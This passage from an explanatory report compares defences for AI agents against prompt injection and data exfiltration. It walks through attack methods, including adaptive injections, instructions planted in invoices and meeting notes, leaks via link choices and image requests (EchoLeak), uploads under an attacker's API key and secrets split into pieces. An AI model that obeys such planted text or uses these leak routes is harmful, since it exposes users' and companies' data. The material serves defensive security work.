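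The checker blocked every dangerous call in both tests. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which forbids those calls. The advantage is that a company gets the same result whichever model it uses.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording from 2024. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an automated attacker. A language model writes an injection, and the software tries it on several user tasks. The model then receives the number of successes and writes another version, for up to six rounds. It isn't told which defence the agent has.

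Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including Progent and PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences resembling planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |

PIGuard's perfect score depended on the wording of the standard attack. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text looked like ordinary billing information with a new account number. PIGuard found no instruction to remove, and the agent paid the attacker. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one against the undefended agent, partly because subtle wording is less forceful than a blunt command.

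Progent's score barely changed, because its final check depends on the tool call, not the wording of the injection. With four other models, the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent at most 4.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real system might do better. They also used a weaker agent than Shi and colleagues and left out the office tasks, so their 8.2% isn't directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' 1.0%.

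The results also depended on how much the user's request left open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups and measured the standard attack against GPT-4o-mini with no defence:

| What the request contains | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to this one | 43.3% |
| The action, with some details in a file or message | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% |
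| No specific action | Do everything on my to-do list | 87.5% |

Progent kept most of these figures low, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash the adaptive attack succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases where the request contained no specific action, compared with less than 4% of cases in each of the other groups. The sample is small, but a higher rate makes sense because a vague request gives the policy-writing model little to base its rules on.

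Progent also blocks the most legitimate work when requests are vague. Ma and colleagues ran it on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose 60 tasks in software development, shopping and everyday life are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the tasks without a defence and 4 with Progent. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 22 to 1. On AgentDojo, Progent had lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by only 3.5 percentage points.

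Despite the lost work, 12.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded on AgentDyn. Few companies would keep a checker that stopped most of an agent's work. Fixed rules, like those for the accounts agent, should avoid most of this loss.

### What a score of zero leaves out

A small test in which no attacks succeed is weak evidence that an agent is safe, even from the attack tested. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about one test out of 20. Kodathala's result for Claude Fable 5 is therefore compatible with a fairly high risk. Larger tests reduce this uncertainty, but only for attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for others.

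A test result of zero successful attacks can be much more reliable when the defence is a policy checker. If the policy allows email only to one supplier, the checker will refuse all other recipients however many times the attacker tries. This holds only while the policy stays correct and every tool call passes through the checker.

The score can still miss a leak that breaks no rule. The example rule for the accounts agent restricts where the agent can send email but not what it writes. Suppose supplier 4,172's record includes an internal note that the company suspects the supplier of overcharging. A planted instruction in the supplier's invoice could make the agent copy that note into its reply. The agent would read a permitted record and write to a permitted address, so Progent would allow both calls.

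Progent can also apply conditions to the text of an email. A pattern could catch account numbers in a known format, but no practical pattern could cover every way of describing the company's suspicion. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions required for the task. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing, which both tried to make a travel agent choose one legitimate hotel over another. They also exclude attacks that affect only the agent's written answer, such as a leak in text shown to a dishonest reader, which wouldn't need a forbidden tool call.

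## Can data be stopped from leaving after an agent has read it?

The note about overcharging can leak because the company separately grants the agent permission to read the supplier's record and permission to email the supplier. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent copy anything in the record into its reply.

Access control applies only when an agent reads data. The database checks that the agent may read the record, then returns a copy it can no longer control. The harness adds the copy to the model's context along with the invoice, and nothing in the model's reply shows which words came from the note.

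Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and found that nearly all broke secure information flow, while fewer than half broke least privilege. Information-flow control tries to prevent such attacks by labelling data by sensitivity and origin, and enforcing where data with each label may go.

### Labels that travel with the data

The Bell–LaPadula model, which grew out of US military work in the 1970s, gives documents and programs a ranked level, such as public or top secret. Its first rule is ordinary access control: a program may not read anything above its own level. Under its second rule, a program may not write to anything below its level, so a program working with secrets can't copy them into a public file. The model exempts certain trusted programs from the second rule because organisations sometimes need to publish information that was once secret.

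Noninterference is a stricter standard, which a system meets if changing the secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe. Even a login page fails, because a stranger whose password guess is refused learns that it was wrong. The accounts agent would meet the standard only if the supplier got the same reply whether or not the note existed.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt these ideas to agents. In their system, a label can record whether data is trusted and who may read it. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything it had in view. If any of that was untrusted, the result is untrusted. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read *x*, then text based on both *x* and *y* has the readers

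*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

For one invoice, the labels would be:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | No | The supplier and accounts staff |
| The supplier's record, including the note | Yes | Accounts staff |
| The model's context, containing both | No | Accounts staff |
| The reply | No | Accounts staff |

The supplier isn't among the permitted readers of the reply, so a checker blocks the email. The checker doesn't need to detect the planted instruction or recognise the note in the text, so paraphrasing the note wouldn't help the attacker.

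The checker would also block a legitimate reply saying that payment is due on Friday, because the model wrote it after reading the whole record. To let that reply through, the company needs a trusted rule that releases some of the data, a step security researchers call declassification. For example, ordinary software could take the payment date directly from the database and put it in a fixed message.

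### Leaving out one ingredient

A company does not need to track data labels if it never gives an agent all the dangerous permissions at once. This is the idea behind Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two.

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, because this usually reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. A planted instruction can still distort ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is meant for people at higher risk, for whom the extra protection is worth the loss of features.

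Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens internal systems. That order doesn't suit the accounts agent, which has to send its reply last. The fallback is human approval, but Meta concedes that this works badly for background tasks and that people may confirm a warning without reading it.

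Both rules also fail to distinguish between a supplier's payment terms and the company's suspicions about that supplier, treating both as private data. Meta's rule does allow one workaround, which is to start a new session with an empty context. The accounts agent could read the invoice in one session and pass only the invoice number and amount to another, which would look up the record and reply. If ordinary software checked that both values were numbers, the second session would contain no text written by the supplier.

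### Two models, one of which never sees the invoice

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a more general version of this separation. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its results go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass around without reading their contents.

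*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the third component, an ordinary program that fills in the variables when a tool runs. For the accounts agent, the privileged model would request a draft reply to the invoice, receive the name of a variable, and have the mail tool send the variable's contents.

This guarantees that the invoice can't add a tool call, because the model that chooses the tools never reads it, but the invoice can still change what goes into the call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

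Costa and colleagues tested a strict version in which the planning model could pass variables along but could not inspect them. They reported that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, even without a policy checker. The agent, which used GPT-4o, completed only 38% to 57% of tasks in the four settings, and some of those successes were lucky guesses or tasks that required no action. An undefended agent completed 70% to 99%.

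### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern has a more serious weakness when the recipient's address also comes from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent will send the document there. Researchers at Google DeepMind described this attack in 2025 and designed CaMeL to prevent it.

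*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and tracks how its variables derive from one another. Each value has tags showing its source and who may read it. When the program reaches a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the recipient's address came from the meeting notes and isn't in the user's known contacts, the system can ask the user before sending anything.

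The design also reduces the data a company sends to an outside model provider. Because the privileged model receives only the user's request, a company could use a provider's model for that role and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines. The accounts agent's invoices and supplier records would then stay inside the company.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its policies. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. A planted instruction replaced the ID, so the agent gave a stranger access, although the steps of its plan were unchanged. A policy requiring the ID to come from a trusted source would have caught this, but it would also have stopped the owner's legitimate request until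 somebody approved the ID.

The choice of Python also causes difficulties. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions, which can abruptly change the order in which a program runs, make the program's data flows hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

CaMeL's designers reported that it effectively solves AgentDojo while giving strong guarantees against exfiltration. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this type, including CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

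### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model look inside a variable when it has to. Doing so adds the variable's label to the model's context, which may rule out later actions. FIDES hides data only when reading it would make the context's label more restrictive.

An invoice might go through FIDES like this:

1. The harness stores the invoice's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the supplier's number.
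2. The planning model requests the record. The database labels each field separately, so the supplier may read the payment terms but not the note.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to draft a reply from the invoice and the payment terms.
4. The draft inherits both labels. The supplier may read both sources, so the checker allows the email.

An instruction planted in the invoice can affect the draft, but the quarantined model never receives the note. If the planning model had passed the whole record to the quarantined model, only accounts staff would be allowed to read the draft, and the checker should block the email.

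Whether the note can leave depends on how the company combines two policies. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context. The other allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues let tools that send data satisfy either policy, assuming that a release decided in a trusted context is deliberate. That assumption is dangerous for the accounts agent because the planning model never reads the invoice. Its context therefore stays trusted, and its decision to reply could send a draft containing the note. The company should require the recipient check every time, or at least require the body of the email to be trusted.

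In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, no attack achieved a goal that the policies forbade when FIDES ran with its policy checks on. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. Hiding text from the model therefore wasn't enough by itself once the model could choose to look at it.

The zero partly reflects how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let the attacker's instruction through. The researchers also ignored attacks that changed only the wording of an answer without breaking confidentiality.

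The cost in completed tasks, with no attack under way, was considerable:

| Setting | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model of the time, handling variables lowered performance by only 6.3 percentage points before the policies blocked anything. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to block.

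The accounts agent should lose less than these averages suggest. It follows the same steps for every invoice, and an invoice's contents affect only the values it fills in. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, and FIDES can in principle complete all of them under the policies they tested.

### Rules about paths

SEAgent, a framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, labels tools, databases and other agents instead of individual pieces of data. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agent can't change. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tool's results reached which agent, and which tool that agent called next. It then compares the graph with a list of forbidden paths. One rule that Ji and colleagues tested blocks any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that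 sends email.

Because the graph covers messages between agents, SEAgent can catch an attack that passes through several of them. In a case study, a web-search agent from an unverified source sent a smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request because the path began with an untrusted agent, even though the lock agent was trusted.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues didn't report how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks survived, and measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank:

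| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

These losses look much smaller than those of FIDES, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In a further test with several cooperating agents, the researchers switched off policy enforcement because the tools were only simulated. The good results from that test therefore show that the framework runs efficiently, but not that its rules avoid interfering with legitimate work.

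SEAgent is a poor fit for the accounts agent. If the company labels the supplier database as highly sensitive, the email rule blocks every reply, because the label applies to the whole database rather than to the field the agent used. The company could change the rule to ask an employee for approval, but SEAgent's prompt includes an option to allow the same pattern permanently. An employee who chose that option once would let through all later replies, including one containing the note. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule mentions, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default.

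### When almost everything becomes restricted

Labels can spread until they stop most useful work. In the Slack tests, the agent with labels and checks but no hidden variables completed only one task in five, because a single untrusted message affected everything it did afterwards.

Costa and colleagues reply that much of this spread is avoidable. Hiding untrusted text in variables keeps its label out of the planning model's context, and labelling each field separately prevents one secret from restricting a whole record. Other researchers have tried to estimate which inputs influenced an answer, so that the answer inherits only those inputs' labels. This could leave more of the agent's work unrestricted, but a wrong estimate could remove a label the answer should have kept.

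Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, think part of the problem is that the planning model doesn't know the rules. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the same enforcement as FIDES but tells the model which label its context has and which tools need a trusted one. Before opening a variable, the model has to justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make next. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, these were the shares of tasks that each agent completed without needing a person's approval:

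| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

This comparison is fairer to information-flow control than a comparison with an undefended agent, because many products already request approval before every consequential action. Even so, about four in ten tasks failed or needed a person.

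Prudentia did better on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitation versions of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model and website, it completed 50% to 85% of tasks without asking for approval, and no attack succeeded. The tasks involved only posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

### Who decides what may be released?

Someone has to decide which data may leave, and who decides depends on the design. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison finds this worrying because he has trouble with such policies even after two decades of working on application security.

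Prudentia can ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, where one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions on average to complete its AgentDojo tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The count assumes no attack and a person who approves every request. If an employee endorses an invoice containing a planted instruction, the instruction becomes trusted too.

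Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets, a single decision that makes private data safe to send. They prefer a person to approve each call, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the purpose. Those are the right things to check for the accounts agent, but approving each call brings back the problem of a tired employee approving 200 invoices a day.

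People may not be good at catching leaks even when they are paying attention. Willison reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the reviewer, and refusing a dangerous command is a different task from spotting a confidential remark in a polite email. Still, the result suggests that human approval is a weak final safeguard.

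A fixed rule is more dependable where the work is repetitive. The company could write four replies in advance, saying that it has received an invoice, scheduled the payment, found an error or passed the matter to a colleague. The model would choose one, and ordinary software would fill in the date and amount from approved fields. The supplier would not get a tailored answer, but the reply would have no field that could hold the note.

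Any such rule also relies on correct labels. If an employee types the suspicion about overcharging into the payment terms field, the checker will treat it as something the supplier may read. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a company could mark a document as trusted after a scanner finds no planted instructions in it, but warn that relying on such scanners can weaken the guarantee.

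### Leaks through the choice of action

Even if the agent can send only fixed replies, the model's choice among them can reveal information. Suppose the agent passes an invoice to a colleague only when the record mentions suspected overcharging. The supplier can then learn of the suspicion from which reply it receives, even though none of the record's text has left the company. Researchers call this an implicit flow.

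Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. This means that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data can't affect what the agent writes where outsiders can see it. But FIDES doesn't prevent implicit flows, so outsiders may still learn something from which sequence the agent follows. The proof also doesn't cover signals such as timing and the size of network messages.

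They reply that full noninterference would make agents nearly useless. Once an agent had read anything secret, the system would have to forbid almost every tool whose effects an outsider could observe. The accounts agent could never answer an invoice after opening a supplier's record. Web browsers and some phone security systems accept the same compromise.

The compromise can fail. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search, so the model could not put private data into an address it made up. But Anthropic also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used a site with many nested links to get Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. The rules permitted each visit. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following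 links found on pages it fetches.

FIDES can limit how much such a choice reveals by restricting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among four replies at most two bits. Costa and colleagues didn't include this feature in their AgentDojo tests. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a supplier who sends many invoices can collect many answers.

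## Can a leak to an approved destination be stopped?

Labels and fixed replies restrict what an agent may send. A company can also restrict where the agent's traffic may go, without needing to know what the agent has read. This works well when an attacker wants the data sent to an unfamiliar address, but much less well when the attacker can collect it at an address the company already uses.

### Blocking all but a few addresses

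Under default-deny egress, the network blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. The exceptions form an allowlist, usually of domain names. The accounts agent would need three entries: the supplier database, the company's mail server and the model provider. If the agent followed a planted instruction to send bank details to the attacker's website, the network would block the connection.

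A default-deny policy works only on traffic that passes through the controls enforcing it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that web search and web fetching bypass the network controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic later narrowed this gap by letting administrators control which sites the agent may fetch when it processes search results, an option available since 29 May 2026 according to *Implement Claude Cowork Securely*, a guide by the security firm PromptArmor.

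An allowlist is also only safe if everything a person can do at an approved address is acceptable. For example, all of the accounts agent's email goes through its mail server first, so the only destination visible on the network is that approved server, even when the agent is writing to a stranger. A component that can read the recipient's address, such as the mail server or a policy checker like Progent, has to check it.

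Data loss prevention software checks the content of outgoing traffic rather than its destination. It searches for sensitive material, such as account numbers in a known format, and blocks or reports what it finds. This works only if the software can see the traffic and recognise the sensitive data. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such software can miss specialist language, while broad rules raise costly false alarms. A rule that blocked every account number would stop the accounts agent from confirming a supplier's own details.

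NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking AI agents, mostly ones that staff use through a chat window. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls among the four weaknesses they usually found in agents they could exploit. Where a company enforced a tight allowlist, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could still often get credentials out, because the agent could read the credentials and repeat them in the chat.

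### A test with an unfamiliar address

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an allowlist works against an attacker who uses their own server. The researchers first placed a secret in the agent's context. The agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned and added it to that context. The user asked only for a summary, but the page contained a planted instruction to send the secret to the attacker.

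The tests varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one piece or in four. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 other runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak, so a company that inspected only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

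The high success rate says little about current agents. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, is small and dates from 2024, and the agent's instructions covered little more than how to call a tool. The comparison between defences is more useful. Lan and colleagues tested these on one version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
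| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 20 |
| Both the tags and the instruction | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 |

The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked it every time. This result was built into the test, because the researchers deliberately chose an address that no reasonable allowlist would include. The failure of the hardened prompts is more informative, because they left the decision to a model that had already read the attacker's text. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could send data through a compromised legitimate site or a trusted site that forwards requests elsewhere.

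A stronger model would follow far fewer planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

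Training a model to distrust outside text couldn't have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped it: an egress control that blocked the outgoing request, and a file restriction that kept the agent from reading the credentials.

Default deny can also reduce the number of actions people have to approve. Claude Code originally asked before each network connection, command or change to a file, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox, where the agent can change files in its own workspace but has no network access unless someone grants it. The number of requests fell by 84%.

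### Data sent in pieces

Lan and colleagues' split attacks show that software that inspects each request separately can miss a secret sent in pieces, because a fragment of a password can look like an ordinary reference number. Sensitive data appeared in the first outgoing request in 96.7% of runs when the instruction asked for the whole secret at once, but in only 26.3% when it asked for four pieces.

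Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in about 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the other runs, apparently because the small model lost track of the extra steps. Lan and colleagues expect models that reason better to follow such instructions more easily, so this protection is probably temporary.

No data escaped when Lan and colleagues tested two content filters, but the filters may not be the reason. Recorded attempts fell to 7 of 30 runs with one filter and to none with the other, although a filter outside the model shouldn't affect what the model tries to do. They also tested the filters only against the version of the attack that sent the secret in one piece.

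Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests across a session to find a secret sent in parts, and limiting how many requests a session can make. The comparison fails if the software can't recognise the secret after putting the parts together, but the limit still works.

### An attacker with an account at the approved address

Large online services give thousands of customers the same address. An attacker could be a customer of the same model provider that the accounts agent is allowed to contact.

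EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that data can leak through a trusted provider's own systems. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the security firm Aim Labs found a way to make Copilot leak that material by sending a single email, without any action by the user. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and a control that removes outside links from Copilot's answers. The data left in an image request sent through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's display rules permitted.

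Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had completed its patch in May. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) writes that he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. Such leaks have continued since. In the Salesforce Agentforce leak, which Salesforce finished fixing in August 2026, data also escaped through the display of an agent's output.

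In a second case, the approved destination was Anthropic's own API. In 2025, Claude became able to make network requests from the environment where it runs code. By default it could reach only a short list of domains, mainly sites that distribute software packages, but the list also included the API, which accepts file uploads from any customer. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's data with the attacker's access key instead of the user's, which put the file in the attacker's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, so four would have been enough for the whole supplier database.

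Embrace The Red reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said that closing it had been a mistake and that such leaks did count as vulnerabilities. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the same leak in Cowork, which had just been released. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's allowlist was partly meant to protect users from this kind of theft. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the agent's code runs.

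The third case involved malware rather than an AI agent. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that the company found in July 2025 on an organisation's network, where intruders had been active for several months. The malware collected its commands from an OpenAI account and left the encrypted results there. It used OpenAI's interface only to store and pass on messages, never to run a model. A filter that checked only the destination would not have distinguished this traffic from ordinary use of an AI service.

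Microsoft says SesameOp misused a normal feature rather than exploiting a flaw, so there was nothing to patch. OpenAI disabled the key and account it believed the intruders had used. It also planned to retire the misused interface in August 2026, but other online services can store messages too.

### Tying traffic to the company's own account

The file-upload case involved an approved address but an unapproved account, so the obvious remedy is to check both. Anthropic now runs a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, inside Cowork's virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's address and passes on only those with the token issued for the current session. If a planted instruction supplies an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

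Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. The attacker's key is valid, and the attacker is entitled to upload files to their own account. The correct account for the traffic is known only on the user's side.

A company could do the same for the accounts agent's model provider. Its proxy would remove any credential the agent supplied and attach the company's own, much like the broker that keeps tokens away from the model. This might have stopped SesameOp at a company that used OpenAI legitimately, because the malware carried its own key.

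The proxy must check more than an ordinary allowlist does. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a simple filter can read the name of the destination but not the account, the operation or the content. To check those, the proxy must decrypt each request, so it handles the company's secrets and becomes worth attacking. Anthropic observes that the standard isolation software in its products held up well, but the allowlist proxy it built itself failed.

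Account checks also have to cover every approved service that can receive data. Embrace The Red suspected that other domains on Claude's default list could allow similar leaks. If an agent is allowed to contact a code-hosting site, for instance, an attacker may have an account there too. Account checks also won't stop a leak if the attacker can already read the company's own account with a service, perhaps through a stolen token, because requests to that account pass the check.

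### Limiting what each request can carry

Anthropic now regards an entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. Least privilege therefore applies to those functions as it does to a database. The accounts agent needs to send prompts to its model provider and receive answers. It has no reason to upload a file, list the files in the account or create an access key, so the proxy can refuse all three.

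Limits on size help when a permitted function can also carry stolen data. Suppose a prompt with one invoice and one supplier's record is never larger than 10 kB, and each invoice takes at most three prompts. The proxy could then enforce two limits:

- With a cap of 10 kB per request, sending the 100 MB supplier table would take 10,000 requests instead of four.
- With a total of 30 kB per invoice, the agent could send at most 6 MB a day while handling 200 invoices, so the table would take at least 17 days.

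The cap on each request is weak by itself because software can make 10,000 requests quickly. The cap on the cumulative total is stronger because an attacker can't lower the total by splitting the data. As with the cap on database records, the company also needs a daily total that carries over from one invoice to the next.

These limits protect the table as a whole much better than they protect any one supplier's data. At 2 kB per record, a single invoice's allowance could hold 15 records. The limits also need to be close to what the work requires. A coding agent that uploads large files every day would need an allowance large enough for a thief to steal data, and a tighter one would keep interrupting its work.

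For email, the nearest equivalent to an account check is to send replies only to the address in the supplier's record, even if the invoice gives a different one. An outsider who forges the supplier's name would then not receive the reply. This doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest, since the stored address is theirs.

### Marked decoy documents

A company can also plant decoy documents that nobody has a legitimate reason to send, and watch for them. Many decoys contact their owner over the internet when someone opens them, but this fails if the thief is offline or gives the file to an AI service that extracts only the text.

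Raz and colleagues (March 2026) put the mark in the text itself, giving each document a hidden identifier that a reader wouldn't notice. When someone submits the document to an AI service, a filter run by the provider looks for an identifier and verifies it cryptographically before a model processes the text. The provider can then block the request or report it. The filter doesn't have to judge whether the content looks sensitive, and in the tests it never flagged an unmarked document.

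Raz and colleagues compared existing files, which they marked without changing the visible words, with generated decoys, in which the choice of words carried part of the identifier. The filter recovered every identifier from both after ordinary copying, conversion and routine clean-up of the text. When someone deliberately tried to remove the marks, it still recovered 97% of identifiers from the best decoys, but the marks in existing files were no longer reliable. A poor combination of methods reduced that 97% to zero, so a company would need to test its own decoys before trusting them.

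The researchers also simulated ransomware that used an outside language model to decide which files were worth taking. Both kinds of document led the filter to block the malware while it was still exploring, before it had encrypted any files.

The scheme depends on AI providers agreeing to run the filter, and it doesn't cover a thief who runs a model on their own computer. But it can identify a stolen document that arrives at an approved provider through an attacker's own account, which an ordinary allowlist can't do.

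Simpler decoys don't need a provider's help. The company could add 50 fictitious suppliers to its database of 50,000 and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads one of them. No genuine invoice would lead the accounts agent to these records. A thief who copied 1,000 records at random would have about a 63% chance of reading at least one decoy, rising to more than 99% for 5,000 records. The fraud check reads the whole table, so it would need an exemption from the alarm. A thief who wanted only one real supplier's bank details would almost certainly avoid the decoys.

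### AI tools nobody approved

Proxies and budgets protect the company only if its agents use them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. An employee who builds an invoice-handling agent on a laptop may give it their own access to the supplier database and a personal account with a model provider.

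A company can find such agents by checking which programs contact AI services. After SesameOp, Microsoft published a search that lists every program contacting OpenAI's interface, with the number of computers and days involved. If the company knows which programs should be on the list, it can investigate the others.

Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that combines this evidence with other signs, such as installed software, configuration files and whether the program also runs system commands. Behaviour alone was unreliable. They wrote three harmless programs that behaved exactly like their test agents but contacted services unrelated to AI, and two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three. The detector flagged none of these programs, nor any of the six other harmless tasks in the test, and it detected each of the 12 test agents in most of that agent's five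 runs.

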